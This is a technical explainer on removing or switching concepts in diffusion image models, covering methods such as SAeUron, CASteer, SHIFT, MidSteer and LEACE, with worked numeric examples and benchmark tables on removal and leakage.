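### Removing styles and objects with SAeUron

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used features to remove concepts. They trained one autoencoder for objects and another for styles, each on activations from a different cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 across all 50 denoising steps. They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 artistic styles.

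To find the features for a concept, they give each feature i a score at every step:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{with})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{with})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{without})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{without})}$$

where μ is a feature's average amount in pictures with or without the concept. Suppose all the features together average 20 units in both sets. A feature for dog ears might average 3 units with dogs and 0.2 without, for a score of 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14. A feature for fur might average 4 and 3.4, for a score of 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03. The method therefore selects the ears, although there is more fur in the dog pictures. Most features score near zero, and one per step is enough for a style.

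During generation, SAeUron changes a selected feature only in patches where its amount s is above average. It replaces s with γμs, where γ is a negative multiplier and μ is the feature's average in pictures with the concept. If μ = 1, s = 3 and γ = −5, the new amount is −15. Projection removal along that feature would set the amount to 0, and reflection would set it to −3, so SAeUron subtracts far more than the picture contained. The decoder then rebuilds the activation, and Cywiński and Deja add back the original reconstruction error.

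They set γ to −1 for every style but tuned it for each object. In an earlier version of the paper, the values for objects ranged from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats. They then used classifiers trained on the benchmark to measure how often the target disappeared and how often everything else remained recognisable.

| SAeUron's task | Target no longer recognised | Other styles or objects of the same kind recognised | Objects (for a style) or styles (for an object) recognised |
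|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a style | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Remove an object | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

Removing 49 of the 50 styles at once left the remaining style recognisable in 96.7% of pictures. For objects, SalUn, which edits the model's weights, did better on all three measures (86.9%, 96.4% and 99.6%).

The removal test is lenient because it only requires that the classifier no longer recognise the target. Removing a horse passes if it leaves a clean landscape, but also if it leaves a horse-shaped smear, since the classifier only has to output a label other than "horse". The retention scores have a similar weakness, because a cat that has changed colour still counts as retained.

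### Measuring how much to subtract from each picture

SAeUron's multiplier is fixed for each object, but pictures differ in how much of a concept they contain. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*, estimate the amount separately for each picture. Their dictionary consists of named concepts instead of learned features, with each vector built from text descriptions of the concept. A vision-language model lists the concepts in the source picture, and the method writes the picture's representation v as a sparse sum of their vectors plus a remainder r:

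$$v = w_{\text{cat}}\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{cat}} + w_{\text{grass}}\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{grass}} + \dots + r$$

To turn the cat into a dog, the method replaces **d**<sub>cat</sub> with **d**<sub>dog</sub> and keeps the weight, the other terms and the remainder. The representation is either the text encoding or the model's noise prediction, so the method is closely related to steering but doesn't change activations in the image network's layers.

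Fitting all the concepts together matters when their vectors overlap. Let the cat vector be (1, 0) and the grass vector (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a picture contains 2 units of cat and 1 of grass, so v = (2.6, 0.8). The dot product with the cat vector is 2.6, which includes 0.6 from the grass. Removing the cat by projection would therefore leave (0, 0.8), damaging the grass. The joint fit gives 2 units of cat, and subtracting them leaves the original grass, (0.6, 0.8). But if grass were missing from the list of concepts, the fit would also give 2.6 units of cat, and subtracting them would damage the grass in the same way as projection.

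Luo and colleagues report that adding this step to existing diffusion editors improved the requested edits and better preserved the rest of the picture. The improvement comes from a better estimate of the strength, which an editor would otherwise need to find by trial and error for every picture.

### Do features separate concepts cleanly?

Learned features are more specific than individual neurons. In SDXL Turbo, pictures that strongly activated the same composition feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. But a feature may not represent what it first appears to. One feature was active on the suit in a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo, but the other pictures that activated it most strongly showed costumed characters in festive scenes. Using that feature to add a suit might also make the scene festive.

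Related concepts can also share features. Cywiński and Deja found that the features selected for dogs often represented ears or paws, which cats and bears have too, and they list similar concepts among SAeUron's weaknesses. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of combinations such as "dogs in cartoon style", after which the model should still draw cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles. SAeUron removed the target combination in 63.0% of pictures but scored only 17.0% for preserving styles and 75.8% for preserving objects.

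SAEParate trains the autoencoder with labels to separate the features of different concepts. Training rewards similar features for pictures of the same concept and different features for pictures of different concepts. The encoder also has an extra layer, because a simple one couldn't separate the concepts well enough. On the same combinations, SAEParate removed 94.1% of targets and scored 93.5% for styles and 91.7% for objects. The features selected for different objects no longer overlapped. However, someone must choose in advance which concepts to separate, whereas an ordinary autoencoder needs no labels.

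The opposite problem is a concept spread over many features, so that removing one or two leaves part of it behind. *SAEmnesia* (2025) also uses labels, but assigns each concept to a single feature. Kim and colleagues compared all three methods on removing ordinary objects:

| Method | Object no longer recognised | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
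| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

SAEmnesia removed far more objects than SAeUron but damaged more of what should have stayed unchanged. SAEParate removed slightly more objects than SAEmnesia and preserved most of what SAeUron had preserved.

Even a perfectly separated feature can damage a picture if the edit pushes the activation too far. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) recorded activations before and after SAeUron-style edits. Negative multipliers spread the values well beyond their normal range. In their pictures of horses, weak edits left the horse in place and strong ones produced severe artefacts. One explanation, based on the autoencoder's formula, is that the amount of a feature is never negative during training, so an amount of −15 makes the decoder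 produce a combination it has never had to produce.

Cassano and colleagues, some of whom had also developed SAEmnesia, therefore use the features only to find the object. Wherever a selected feature is unusually active, their method replaces the whole activation with one from a randomly chosen patch of the same picture where the feature isn't unusually active. A patch of horse might receive the activation of a patch of grass. Every activation then comes from the model itself, and there is no strength to tune. The method averaged up to 95.3% over the three object measures, against 91.5% for SAEmnesia and 95.1% for SAEParate. But it avoids the artefacts by giving up gradual control. It either replaces a patch or leaves it alone, so it can't partly remove an attribute such as a horse's age or colour.

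Another objection is how long the autoencoders take to train. A concept vector needs perhaps 50 pairs of prompts, while the earlier version of *SAeUron* reports training for 28 hours on one graphics card for the object autoencoder and 59 hours for the style autoencoder. Cywiński and Deja reply that a single trained autoencoder works for many concepts and adds only 1.92% to generation time. But it works less well on new concepts. When they trained on half the styles, the method removed the unseen styles in only 51% of pictures.

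Shabalin and colleagues also tested a dictionary made of activations taken directly from the data, which takes minutes instead of hours to build. The method adds an activation whenever the existing entries reconstruct it poorly. These dictionaries reconstructed activations better than learned dictionaries of similar size, and a vision-language model found their entries about as easy to interpret as learned features. On inspection, however, the entries mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the learned features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. Edits that add such objects may therefore still justify the longer training.

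## Removing Snoopy and Van Gogh by subtraction

Gaintseva and colleagues presented CASteer at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as a way to keep a character, a painter's style or unsafe content out of generated pictures. They built a concept vector for Snoopy from 50 pairs of prompts in about seven minutes on a single graphics card. They also measured how removing a concept affected unrelated pictures.

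### How CASteer subtracts a character

CASteer changes the outputs of the cross-attention layers because the prompt influences the picture through them. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered layers outside cross-attention, the pictures were unlike anything the model normally makes. Steering the keys and values, which a cross-attention layer computes directly from the words, lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy only from 74.3 to 62.8, while steering the layer's output lowered it to 48.7. (These scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 250.) Steering a single layer had almost no effect, so CASteer steers all the cross-attention layers. Other methods can work elsewhere in a model, since Surkov and colleagues successfully steered the updates of whole blocks in SDXL Turbo.

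Each pair of prompts names an everyday category with and without the character, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). Both images start from the same noise. CASteer uses a separate vector for each cross-attention layer at each denoising step in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but one vector per layer for all steps in SDXL. When the researchers rebuilt the Snoopy vector from separate sets of prompts, results were similar with 50 or more pairs.

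A vector can contain more than its concept. To see what the vectors for "hat" contained, Gaintseva and colleagues replaced the cross-attention outputs with them, so the model received no other information from the prompt. Every picture showed a woman in a hat. The vectors came from pairs of prompts such as "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", so the girl should have cancelled out. Either the cancellation was incomplete or the model associates hats with women. In both cases, subtracting the hat vectors could also change the person's gender.

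CASteer subtracts the concept vector from each patch, scaled by β times the patch's dot product with that vector. Subtracting a fixed amount everywhere removed less of Snoopy and changed other characters more. With a fixed strength of 2, the CLIP score for Snoopy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell only from 78.5 to 72.7, and the FID between the edited and unedited models' pictures of Mickey Mouse was 141. With the dot product and β = 2, the Snoopy score fell to 45.8 and the FID for Mickey was 93.

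The default is β = 2, a reflection, because it preserves the activation's length. If h is the original activation, h′ the edited one and s the concept vector, then

$$\lVert h'\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - \beta(2-\beta)\langle h,s\rangle^2$$

The last term is zero at β = 2. The activation gets shorter for β between 0 and 2 and longer above 2. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID on ordinary captions stayed between 13 and 14 up to β = 2, then rose to 21 at β = 2.5 and 51 at β = 4. SDXL and SANA, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention layers, did not show this damage, so the increase in length can't fully explain it.

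Clipping, which leaves patches with a negative dot product unchanged, matters more at higher strengths. Without it, a patch with a dot product of −1 ends up at 1 when β = 2 and at 3 when β = 4. In a safety test on SANA, raising β from 2 to 4 increased total detections from 9 to 21 without clipping, while the total with clipping was 2 at both strengths. Even with clipping, subtraction still changes a patch whose dot product is positive for some unrelated reason.

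Without clipping, an engineer can store the edit in the model's weights. Gaintseva and colleagues give the formula for this with β = 1, although their experiments use β = 2. In the safety test on SDXL, the total fell from 282 to 86 at β = 1 and to 27 at β = 2, so an engineer who wants the stronger removal has to store the edit with β = 2.

### Snoopy and five controls

For the main test, Gaintseva and colleagues removed Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 800 pictures each of Snoopy, Mickey, Spongebob, Pikachu, a dog and a legislator. The last five are controls, which the edit should not change. FID here compares the edited model's pictures of each control with the unedited model's. The table compares the clipped version of CASteer with SPM and DoCo, which both need training for each concept.

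| | Unedited | CASteer | DoCo | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for Snoopy (lower is better) | 78.5 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 60.9 |
| CLIP score for Mickey (higher is better) | 74.7 | 70.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| FID, Mickey (lower is better) | – | 89.6 | 31.1 | 22.1 |
| FID, Spongebob | – | 81.4 | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| FID, Pikachu | – | 34.4 | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| FID, dog | – | 31.8 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| FID, legislator | – | 37.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

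CASteer and DoCo removed Snoopy about equally well, but CASteer's FID was between two and seven times as high on every control. Its effect was largest on Mickey and Spongebob, the other cartoon characters, as we would expect if the Snoopy vector also contains something like "cartoon". The change in the legislators is harder to explain. Their CLIP score barely moved, from 61.0 to 60.8, so the pictures still showed legislators, but their FID of 37.1 means that the pictures changed in other ways. Clipping helped only a little, lowering the average FID of the controls from 57 to 55. Without it, the Snoopy score was slightly lower, at 45.8.

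These figures conflict with some of the claims for the method. In the conference abstract, Gaintseva and colleagues say it makes adjustments "without altering unaffected regions", and they describe most of the unrelated pictures from SDXL as almost identical to the originals. But the clipped version's FID on SDXL ranged from 20.0 for legislators to 70.7 for Mickey, whereas identical sets of pictures would have an FID of zero, however small the sets.

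DoCo has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. When prompts described Mickey without naming him, DoCo and SPM often failed to remove him, while CASteer usually succeeded, as one would expect of a method that measures the concept in the activations. In the safety test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DoCo raised total detections from 646 to 906, while CASteer with clipping lowered them to 7.

People who judged some of the pictures found Snoopy in 44.4% of SPM's, 3.3% of CASteer's and none from Receler, another trained method. They also ranked the methods by how much of Mickey remained in the Mickey pictures. SPM came first, followed by CASteer and then Receler, so the methods that removed Snoopy more reliably also preserved less of Mickey. This human evaluation did not include DoCo, which had done well at both removal and preservation in the automatic scores.

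### Van Gogh and the other painters

Gaintseva and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style and checked the effect on the styles of Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. They asked GPT-4o whether each picture was in the style of the artist named in its prompt, and used LPIPS to measure how much each picture differed from the unedited one. They compared CASteer with Concept Ablation, which retrains part of the model, and with UCE and RECE, which edit its weights directly.

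| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Other artists recognised | LPIPS, Van Gogh pictures | LPIPS, other artists' pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | – |
| CASteer, clipped | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| CASteer, unclipped | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| RECE | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UCE | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

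From the bottom row to the top, the methods remove more of Van Gogh but also change the other artists' pictures more. CASteer changed the other artists' pictures about two thirds as much as Van Gogh's. UCE hardly changed them, but GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh as often as before the edit. An edit that doesn't work can easily have a low LPIPS on unrelated pictures, so that score means little without the removal rate.

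The recognition rates for Van Gogh are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 pictures per method. The gap would then be two pictures between the two versions of CASteer and 14 between CASteer and UCE.

The effect on other styles also depends on which artist is removed. When Gaintseva and colleagues removed the style of Kelly McKernan, a contemporary illustrator, recognition of it fell from 0.80 to 0.05, while recognition of four other modern artists fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Pictures in those four artists' styles still changed by an LPIPS of 0.28. Recognition alone understates leakage, because an edit can change a picture's composition considerably and leave its style recognisable.

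In a separate check on 30,000 ordinary captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 13.02 with the clipped safety vector switched on and 14.04 without it. This FID measures distance from real photographs, so the scores show only that the pictures remained realistic, and the one-point drop means that the edit changed some of them.

### Subtracting only where the concept is

Steering fewer layers can reduce the side effects. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered only the last 36 cross-attention layers of SDXL, GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh in none of the pictures, the same as with all layers, and the LPIPS of the other artists' pictures fell from 0.19 to 0.12. In the Snoopy test, the controls also changed less, with the FID for Mickey falling from 69 to 44, but Snoopy was harder to remove, with a score of 57.2 instead of 48.7. Late layers mostly set texture, which may be why steering them alone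 works better on a painter's brushwork than on a dog's shape.

*RASteer* (2026) instead corrects the vector to be subtracted. It takes a list of concepts to keep and projects their shared part out of that vector. Suppose the vector for Snoopy is (0.8, 0.6), the vector for Mickey is (0, 1), and a patch of Mickey has the activation (0, 5). The patch's dot product with the Snoopy vector is 3. Reflection subtracts twice this, 6 × (0.8, 0.6), and leaves (−4.8, 1.4), so the Mickey component falls from 5 to 1.4. Projecting Mickey out of the Snoopy vector and rescaling it gives (1, 0). The patch's dot product with this new vector is 0, so reflection leaves the patch unchanged.

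This correction is the conditional manipulation that Shen and colleagues used on faces, with an added step that sets the strength according to how much the concepts overlap. It makes the removal less complete when the unwanted concept is present. A patch of Snoopy at (4, 3) becomes (−4, 3) instead of (−4, −3), so whatever Snoopy shares with Mickey remains. The correction also covers only the concepts that someone thought to list.

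Both CASteer and *RASteer* use a dot product or a fixed strength without learning where "absent" begins. Suppose patches with bananas average 5 along the banana vector and patches without them average 3. Reflection would turn 3 into −3 in a picture that has no bananas. DSAS, which *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* introduced in December 2025, learns the boundary from examples. For each layer, it trains a classifier to tell activations for prompts with the concept from activations for unrelated prompts. The classifier's output g, between 0 and 1, then scales any chosen edit T:

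$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

If T would move an activation by 3 units, the activation moves by 2.7 in a patch with g = 0.9 and by 0.3 in a patch with g = 0.1. Layers where the classifier is less than 75% accurate receive no edit.

The test on images used the one-step generator DMD2 and six harmless concepts, including bananas, castles and elephants, as stand-ins for unwanted content. The goal was to blur any picture that contained the concept. Each concept had 32 training prompts and 16 new test prompts, with equal numbers of unrelated prompts as controls. An ordinary averaged vector blurred pictures with and without the concept equally. DSAS made the pictures with the concept much blurrier and kept the others closer to the originals.

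Within a picture, the edit was less selective. In one example, the classifier's output was highest over the bananas but also clearly raised across the rest of the image, and the blur spread there too. This could happen because DSAS averages the activations over each whole picture before training the classifier, so the training examples don't show which patches held the banana. Cassano and colleagues instead use the features of a sparse autoencoder to mark individual patches, but that again requires hours of training.

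### Steering the text side of newer transformers

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no separate cross-attention layers for CASteer to steer. In FLUX's first 19 blocks, words and image patches form two sequences that exchange information through joint attention. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) subtracts the concept from the text sequence after each of these blocks.

The method edits the block's output because the block adds an update to its input, and the input may already carry Snoopy. Suppose a text activation enters the block as 5 with Snoopy in the prompt and 2 without, and the block adds 2 and 1 respectively. The outputs are 7 and 3. Correcting only the update gives 5 + 1 = 6, which still includes the 3 extra units from the input. Subtracting the difference between the outputs, 4, from 7 gives the desired 3. In practice, steering the attention results instead of the outputs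 removed Snoopy about equally well but changed the controls more, with an average FID of 59 compared with 43.

SHIFT builds its Snoopy vectors from 20 pairs of prompts, with one vector for each block and each position in the text. It records them only at the first denoising step and uses them at every step. This lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy (a cosine multiplied by 100) from 28.0 in the unedited model to 18.7, the same score as with vectors recorded separately for each step. In FLUX.1-schnell, which takes four steps, the directions at the last two steps differed considerably from the first. The reused vectors still work because the text sequence has little influence by then. Steering only the first two steps gave a score of 18.8, compared with 26.5 for steering only the last two.

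The vectors also carry over between versions. When Konovalova and colleagues used vectors from schnell in FLUX.1-dev, which takes 28 steps, the Snoopy score fell from 27.4 to 17.0. Vectors from dev itself lowered it to 16.4, and the controls changed by about the same amount in both cases.

They raised the strength in steps on schnell to see how removal trades off against leakage. The last column below gives the average FID, measured against the unedited model's pictures, for the same five controls as in the CASteer test.

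| Strength | CLIP score for Snoopy | Average FID of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 33 |
| 15 | 21.5 | 39 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 43 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 50 |

SHIFT also edits a separate summary of the prompt, so the first row isn't zero. On average, the edit and the damage to everything else both change gradually with the strength. The controls' CLIP scores hardly changed over the same range. Mickey's went from 26.6 to 25.8, so the images still showed Mickey, though they were different pictures.

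The full method adjusts the strength to the prompt. It multiplies a base value by the similarity between the prompt and the concept, capped, and by a factor from a classifier that estimates whether the concept is still present. The median strength was 28 on Snoopy prompts and about 1 on the controls. With this adjustment, the Snoopy score fell to 14.4, but the controls' FID averaged 65, so a low median strength evidently doesn't guarantee that the control pictures stay the same. Concept Ablation did worse on both measures, at 22.5 and 114.

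The adjustment worked better for Van Gogh, where Konovalova and colleagues switched steering off entirely for prompts below a similarity threshold. On schnell, GPT-4o's recognition of Van Gogh fell from 80% to 20%, while its recognition of the other famous artists fell only from 85% to 81%. UCE had left Van Gogh recognisable on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on schnell it reduced recognition of his style to 23% and of the others to 75%, so its earlier failure does not apply to weight edits in general. For McKernan, SHIFT lowered recognition from 88% to 30%, but recognition of the other modern artists also fell, from 86% to 75%, so the threshold did not protect every neighbouring style.

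Small objects gave the worst results. Konovalova and colleagues tried to remove glasses, hats and smiles from pictures of people, and used LPIPS to measure the change outside the object. On average, two annotators found the object in 85% of pictures without steering, 79.5% at the lowest steering strength and 49.1% at the highest. LPIPS outside the object was already 0.27 at the lowest strength, and rose to 0.54 at the highest. Even the strongest edit removed fewer than half of the objects, while changing the rest of the picture substantially. Konovalova and colleagues acknowledge this, and present SHIFT as a way to keep concepts out of new pictures, not as a tool for local editing.

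The paper reports that with the safety vector on schnell, total detections on the safety prompts fell from 612 to 105. On 5,000 unrelated captions, FID rose from 31.63 to 31.91 and the CLIP score fell from 31.59 to 31.50. As in the CASteer test, this FID measures distance from real photographs.

In *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues use an even simpler edit on the text side. Each pair of prompts replaces the unwanted concept with a substitute, for example a named celebrity with an anonymous person. They take the difference in activations at a single middle block, halfway through denoising, using only the words that differ. They then add this vector to every text token in several early and middle blocks, at every step. This moves the picture towards the substitute, so the same method can turn a Monet into pixel art or a monochrome picture.

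In Stable Diffusion 3.5, removal depended heavily on which blocks received the vector. A celebrity detector scored the unedited pictures at 0.602. Adding the vector only in middle blocks lowered the score to 0.547, while adding it only in early blocks lowered it to 0.322 but distorted the pictures. Adding it in both lowered the score to 0.020. Building a separate vector for each block worked about as well, at 0.029, which suggests that the direction changes little from block to block. Celebrity removal improved sharply as the strength rose from 10 to 60, then levelled off. This makes the strength easy to choose but leaves little room for partial removal.

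The vector has no adjustment for the prompt, so it also acts on pictures that have nothing to do with celebrities. Li and colleagues checked these on ordinary captions:

| Model and edit | FID, before and after | CLIP score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, celebrities | 17.85 → 18.34 | 0.329 → 0.305 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, art styles | 17.85 → 18.91 | 0.329 → 0.325 |
| FLUX.1-dev, celebrities | 19.83 → 19.92 | 0.319 → 0.310 |
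| FLUX.1-dev, art styles | 19.83 → 20.01 | 0.319 → 0.294 |

FID rose only slightly, but the CLIP score fell by 0.024 for celebrities on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and by 0.025 for art styles on FLUX, meaning that these images matched their captions less well after an edit that should not have affected them. Mickey's score in the SHIFT test fell about half as much on the same scale, from 0.267 to 0.255, even though Mickey was one of the controls most similar to the removed concept.

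## Turning horses into motorcycles, and what else changes

When an editor removes Snoopy from a picture, the model determines what appears in his place, but in concept switching the editor also chooses the replacement. *MidSteer*, which Gaintseva and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests concept switching by turning horses into motorcycles in Stable Diffusion XL.

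The paper compares three methods that steer every cross-attention layer. The baseline is plain reflection, as in CASteer, along a vector that separates horses from motorcycles. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer also correct for correlations between the numbers in an activation. The researchers put each subject into 80 prompt templates with ten random seeds each, for 800 pictures per subject. They ran each method at the strength that should produce one full switch, which is 2 for reflection and LEACE-Switch and 1 for MidSteer. FID again measures the distance from the unedited model's pictures.

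| | Unedited | Plain reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse prompts: CLIP score for "horse" | 71.0 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Horse prompts: CLIP score for "motorcycle" | 49.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Motorcycle prompts: CLIP score for "horse" | 51.8 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 51.9 |
| Motorcycle prompts: CLIP score for "motorcycle" | 70.7 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| FID, motorcycle | – | 212.4 | 207.6 | 12.7 |
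| FID, cow | – | 42.7 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| FID, pig | – | 18.9 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| FID, dog | – | 28.6 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| FID, legislator | – | 24.6 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but plain reflection and LEACE-Switch also produced horses when the prompt asked for a motorcycle. MidSteer left motorcycles almost unchanged.

The other four subjects remained recognisable. The cow's CLIP score fell from 72.7 to 70.9 with plain reflection and to 72.2 with the other two methods, and the scores for pigs, dogs and legislators changed by at most 0.2. The pictures still changed, as measured by FID. Of the three methods, plain reflection changed cows, pigs and dogs the most but legislators the least. The paper's discussion doesn't mention this exception.

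### Why reflection also works backwards

Suppose an activation has three numbers that measure horse, motorcycle and cow. A horse is (1, 0, 0) and a motorcycle is (0, 1, 0). The vector from motorcycle to horse, scaled to length 1, is about (0.71, −0.71, 0). Reflecting an activation along this vector swaps its first two numbers. The horse becomes (0, 1, 0), as intended, and the motorcycle becomes (1, 0, 0).

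Cows presumably resemble horses a little, so we can represent a cow as (0.3, 0, 0.9). Reflection turns this into (0, 0.3, 0.9), which is still mostly a cow but now slightly resembles a motorcycle instead of a horse.

CASteer's clipped variant would avoid the backward switch in this example, because the motorcycle's dot product with the concept vector is negative (−0.71). Plain steering in *MidSteer* has no clipping, so the failure on motorcycles comes from unclipped reflection and doesn't apply to every method that uses a single vector. Unlike the three methods in the table, however, the clipped variant can't be stored in the model's weights.

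### LEACE, the smallest sufficient change

LEACE-Switch and MidSteer both extend LEACE, a method for removing concepts. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) designed LEACE to change activations so that no linear predictor can recover a concept from them. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and adds a constant. They proved that no such predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept.

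The main step of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output for the group's average activation. If the penalty for errors is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, the average penalty over a group is at least the penalty for the average output. Replacing every activation with its group's average therefore can't raise the average penalty. If the two groups have the same average, the predictor then receives the same input every time, so a constant guess does just as well.

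Equal averages also mean that every number in the activation has zero covariance with the concept's label, which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Many edits achieve this, including setting every activation to zero, which would destroy the picture. An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. LEACE is the affine edit that achieves zero covariance with the smallest mean squared change.

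For a single concept, subtract the overall mean from the activations first, and call the result h. Let c be the list of covariances between each number and the label, which points in the same direction as the difference between the two averages. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Then LEACE is

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot S^{-1}c}{c\cdot S^{-1}c}\;c$$

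The vector S⁻¹c determines how much to subtract, and c determines the direction. Plain projection removal uses c for both. The two methods give the same result when S is the identity matrix, which means the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Suppose the first number measures horse and the second measures grass, and pictures of horses often contain grass:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

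Here S⁻¹c is (1, 0), because multiplying S by (1, 0) gives c. LEACE therefore uses only the horse number and subtracts (1, 0.6) times that number.

| Activation | After LEACE | After plain projection removal |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1): extra grass, no extra horse | (0, 1) | (−0.44, 0.74) |
| (1, 0): extra horse, average grass | (0, −0.6) | (0.26, −0.44) |

In the first row, the activation (0, 1) contains grass but no horse. Its dot product with c is still 0.6, so plain projection removal removes some of the grass and pushes the horse number below zero. LEACE leaves the activation unchanged.

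In the second row, LEACE removes 0.6 of the grass along with the horse. Setting only the horse number to zero would have kept the grass, but a predictor could still have used the grass to predict where the horses had been. Even the smallest change that prevents this alters correlated attributes, because they also predict the concept. Averaged over all activations in the example, the squared change is 1 for deleting the horse number alone, 1.36 for LEACE and 1.53 for plain projection removal.

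For an editor who wants to remove the horse but keep the meadow, the missing grass is leakage. LEACE was designed to hide the concept from predictors, not to prevent this leakage. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as grass. This preserves only an average relationship, so the grass in any one picture may still change.

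### What the correction gains, and where the proof stops

To measure the benefit of allowing for correlations, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The unedited model needed 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text. This rose to 1.73 with LEACE, which allows for correlations, and to 3.24 with SAL, a similar method that ignores them. Removing random directions instead left the figure at 0.69, so the model evidently relies on parts of speech. LEACE avoided nearly 60% of the increase that SAL caused.

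*MidSteer* reports a similar benefit when removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion XL. At strength 2, plain reflection lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 74.3 to 47.0, and the corrected version lowered it to 48.3. The FID for Mickey was 90.5 with plain reflection and 48.2 with the correction, and for Spongebob it was 85.2 and 57.8. Legislators were again the exception, with an FID of 31.7 with plain reflection and 36.4 with the correction. This may be because S⁻¹c gives extra weight to directions in which ordinary activations vary little, so an unusual picture can have a large dot product with it by chance.

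The proof doesn't guarantee that the concept disappears from the picture. When Gaintseva and colleagues used LEACE at strength 1 to remove chihuahuas from SANA, the CLIP score for "chihuahua" fell only from 76.4 to 73.0, so most of the pictures probably still showed chihuahuas. At strength 2, the score was 49.3. An image generator's later layers are nonlinear and can use traces of the concept that no linear predictor can detect.

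How edits to different layers combine may also matter. Belrose and colleagues warn that fitting LEACE to every layer of the unedited model and then editing all the layers together may leave some of the concept in place. Instead, they fit each layer after editing the earlier ones, as activation transport does. Gaintseva and colleagues compute each model's covariance matrices once and reuse them for every concept, so they can't have adjusted them for each concept's edits to earlier layers.

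*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can have the same average with and without a concept and still be useful for ranking examples by that concept. Suppose a score is always 0 without the concept, and with it is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 the rest. Both averages are 0, but a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it 75% of the time.

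### A switch in one direction

LEACE-Switch uses a single label, for example 1 for horses and 0 for motorcycles. LEACE brings the activations' covariance with this label to zero, while LEACE-Switch reverses its sign by subtracting twice as much. This necessarily moves each group to where the other was. It also assumes that every picture belongs to one of the two groups, which isn't true of a picture of a cow.

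MidSteer uses separate labels for the two concepts. After the edit, the activations must have the same covariance with the horse label as the original activations had with the motorcycle label:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h',\ \text{horse}) = \operatorname{Cov}(h,\ \text{motorcycle})$$

There is no matching condition that sends motorcycles to horses, so the switch has only one direction. Write c<sub>H</sub> and c<sub>M</sub> for the covariances of the original activations with the two labels. The smallest affine edit that satisfies the condition, with a strength β, is

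$$h' = h + \beta\,\frac{h\cdot S^{-1}c_H}{c_H\cdot S^{-1}c_H}\,(c_M-c_H)$$

The fraction measures how much of the horse concept the activation contains. The edit replaces that with the same amount of the motorcycle concept. If c<sub>M</sub> is zero, the edit removes the horse concept without replacing it, and the formula becomes LEACE.

If the numbers in the three-number example are uncorrelated with equal variance, and c<sub>H</sub> is (1, 0, 0) and c<sub>M</sub> is (0, 1, 0), then at β = 1 the horse (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0). The motorcycle (0, 1, 0) has no horse component, so it doesn't change. A motorcycle with a small horse component, at (0.2, 1, 0), becomes (0, 1.2, 0), which is further from a horse than before.

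The cow (0.3, 0, 0.9) becomes (0, 0.3, 0.9), as it did with reflection. MidSteer protects the target concept, but it protects other subjects only through the correction for correlations. This fits the results, in which MidSteer and LEACE-Switch had nearly the same FID for cows, pigs, dogs and legislators, and differed greatly only on motorcycles.

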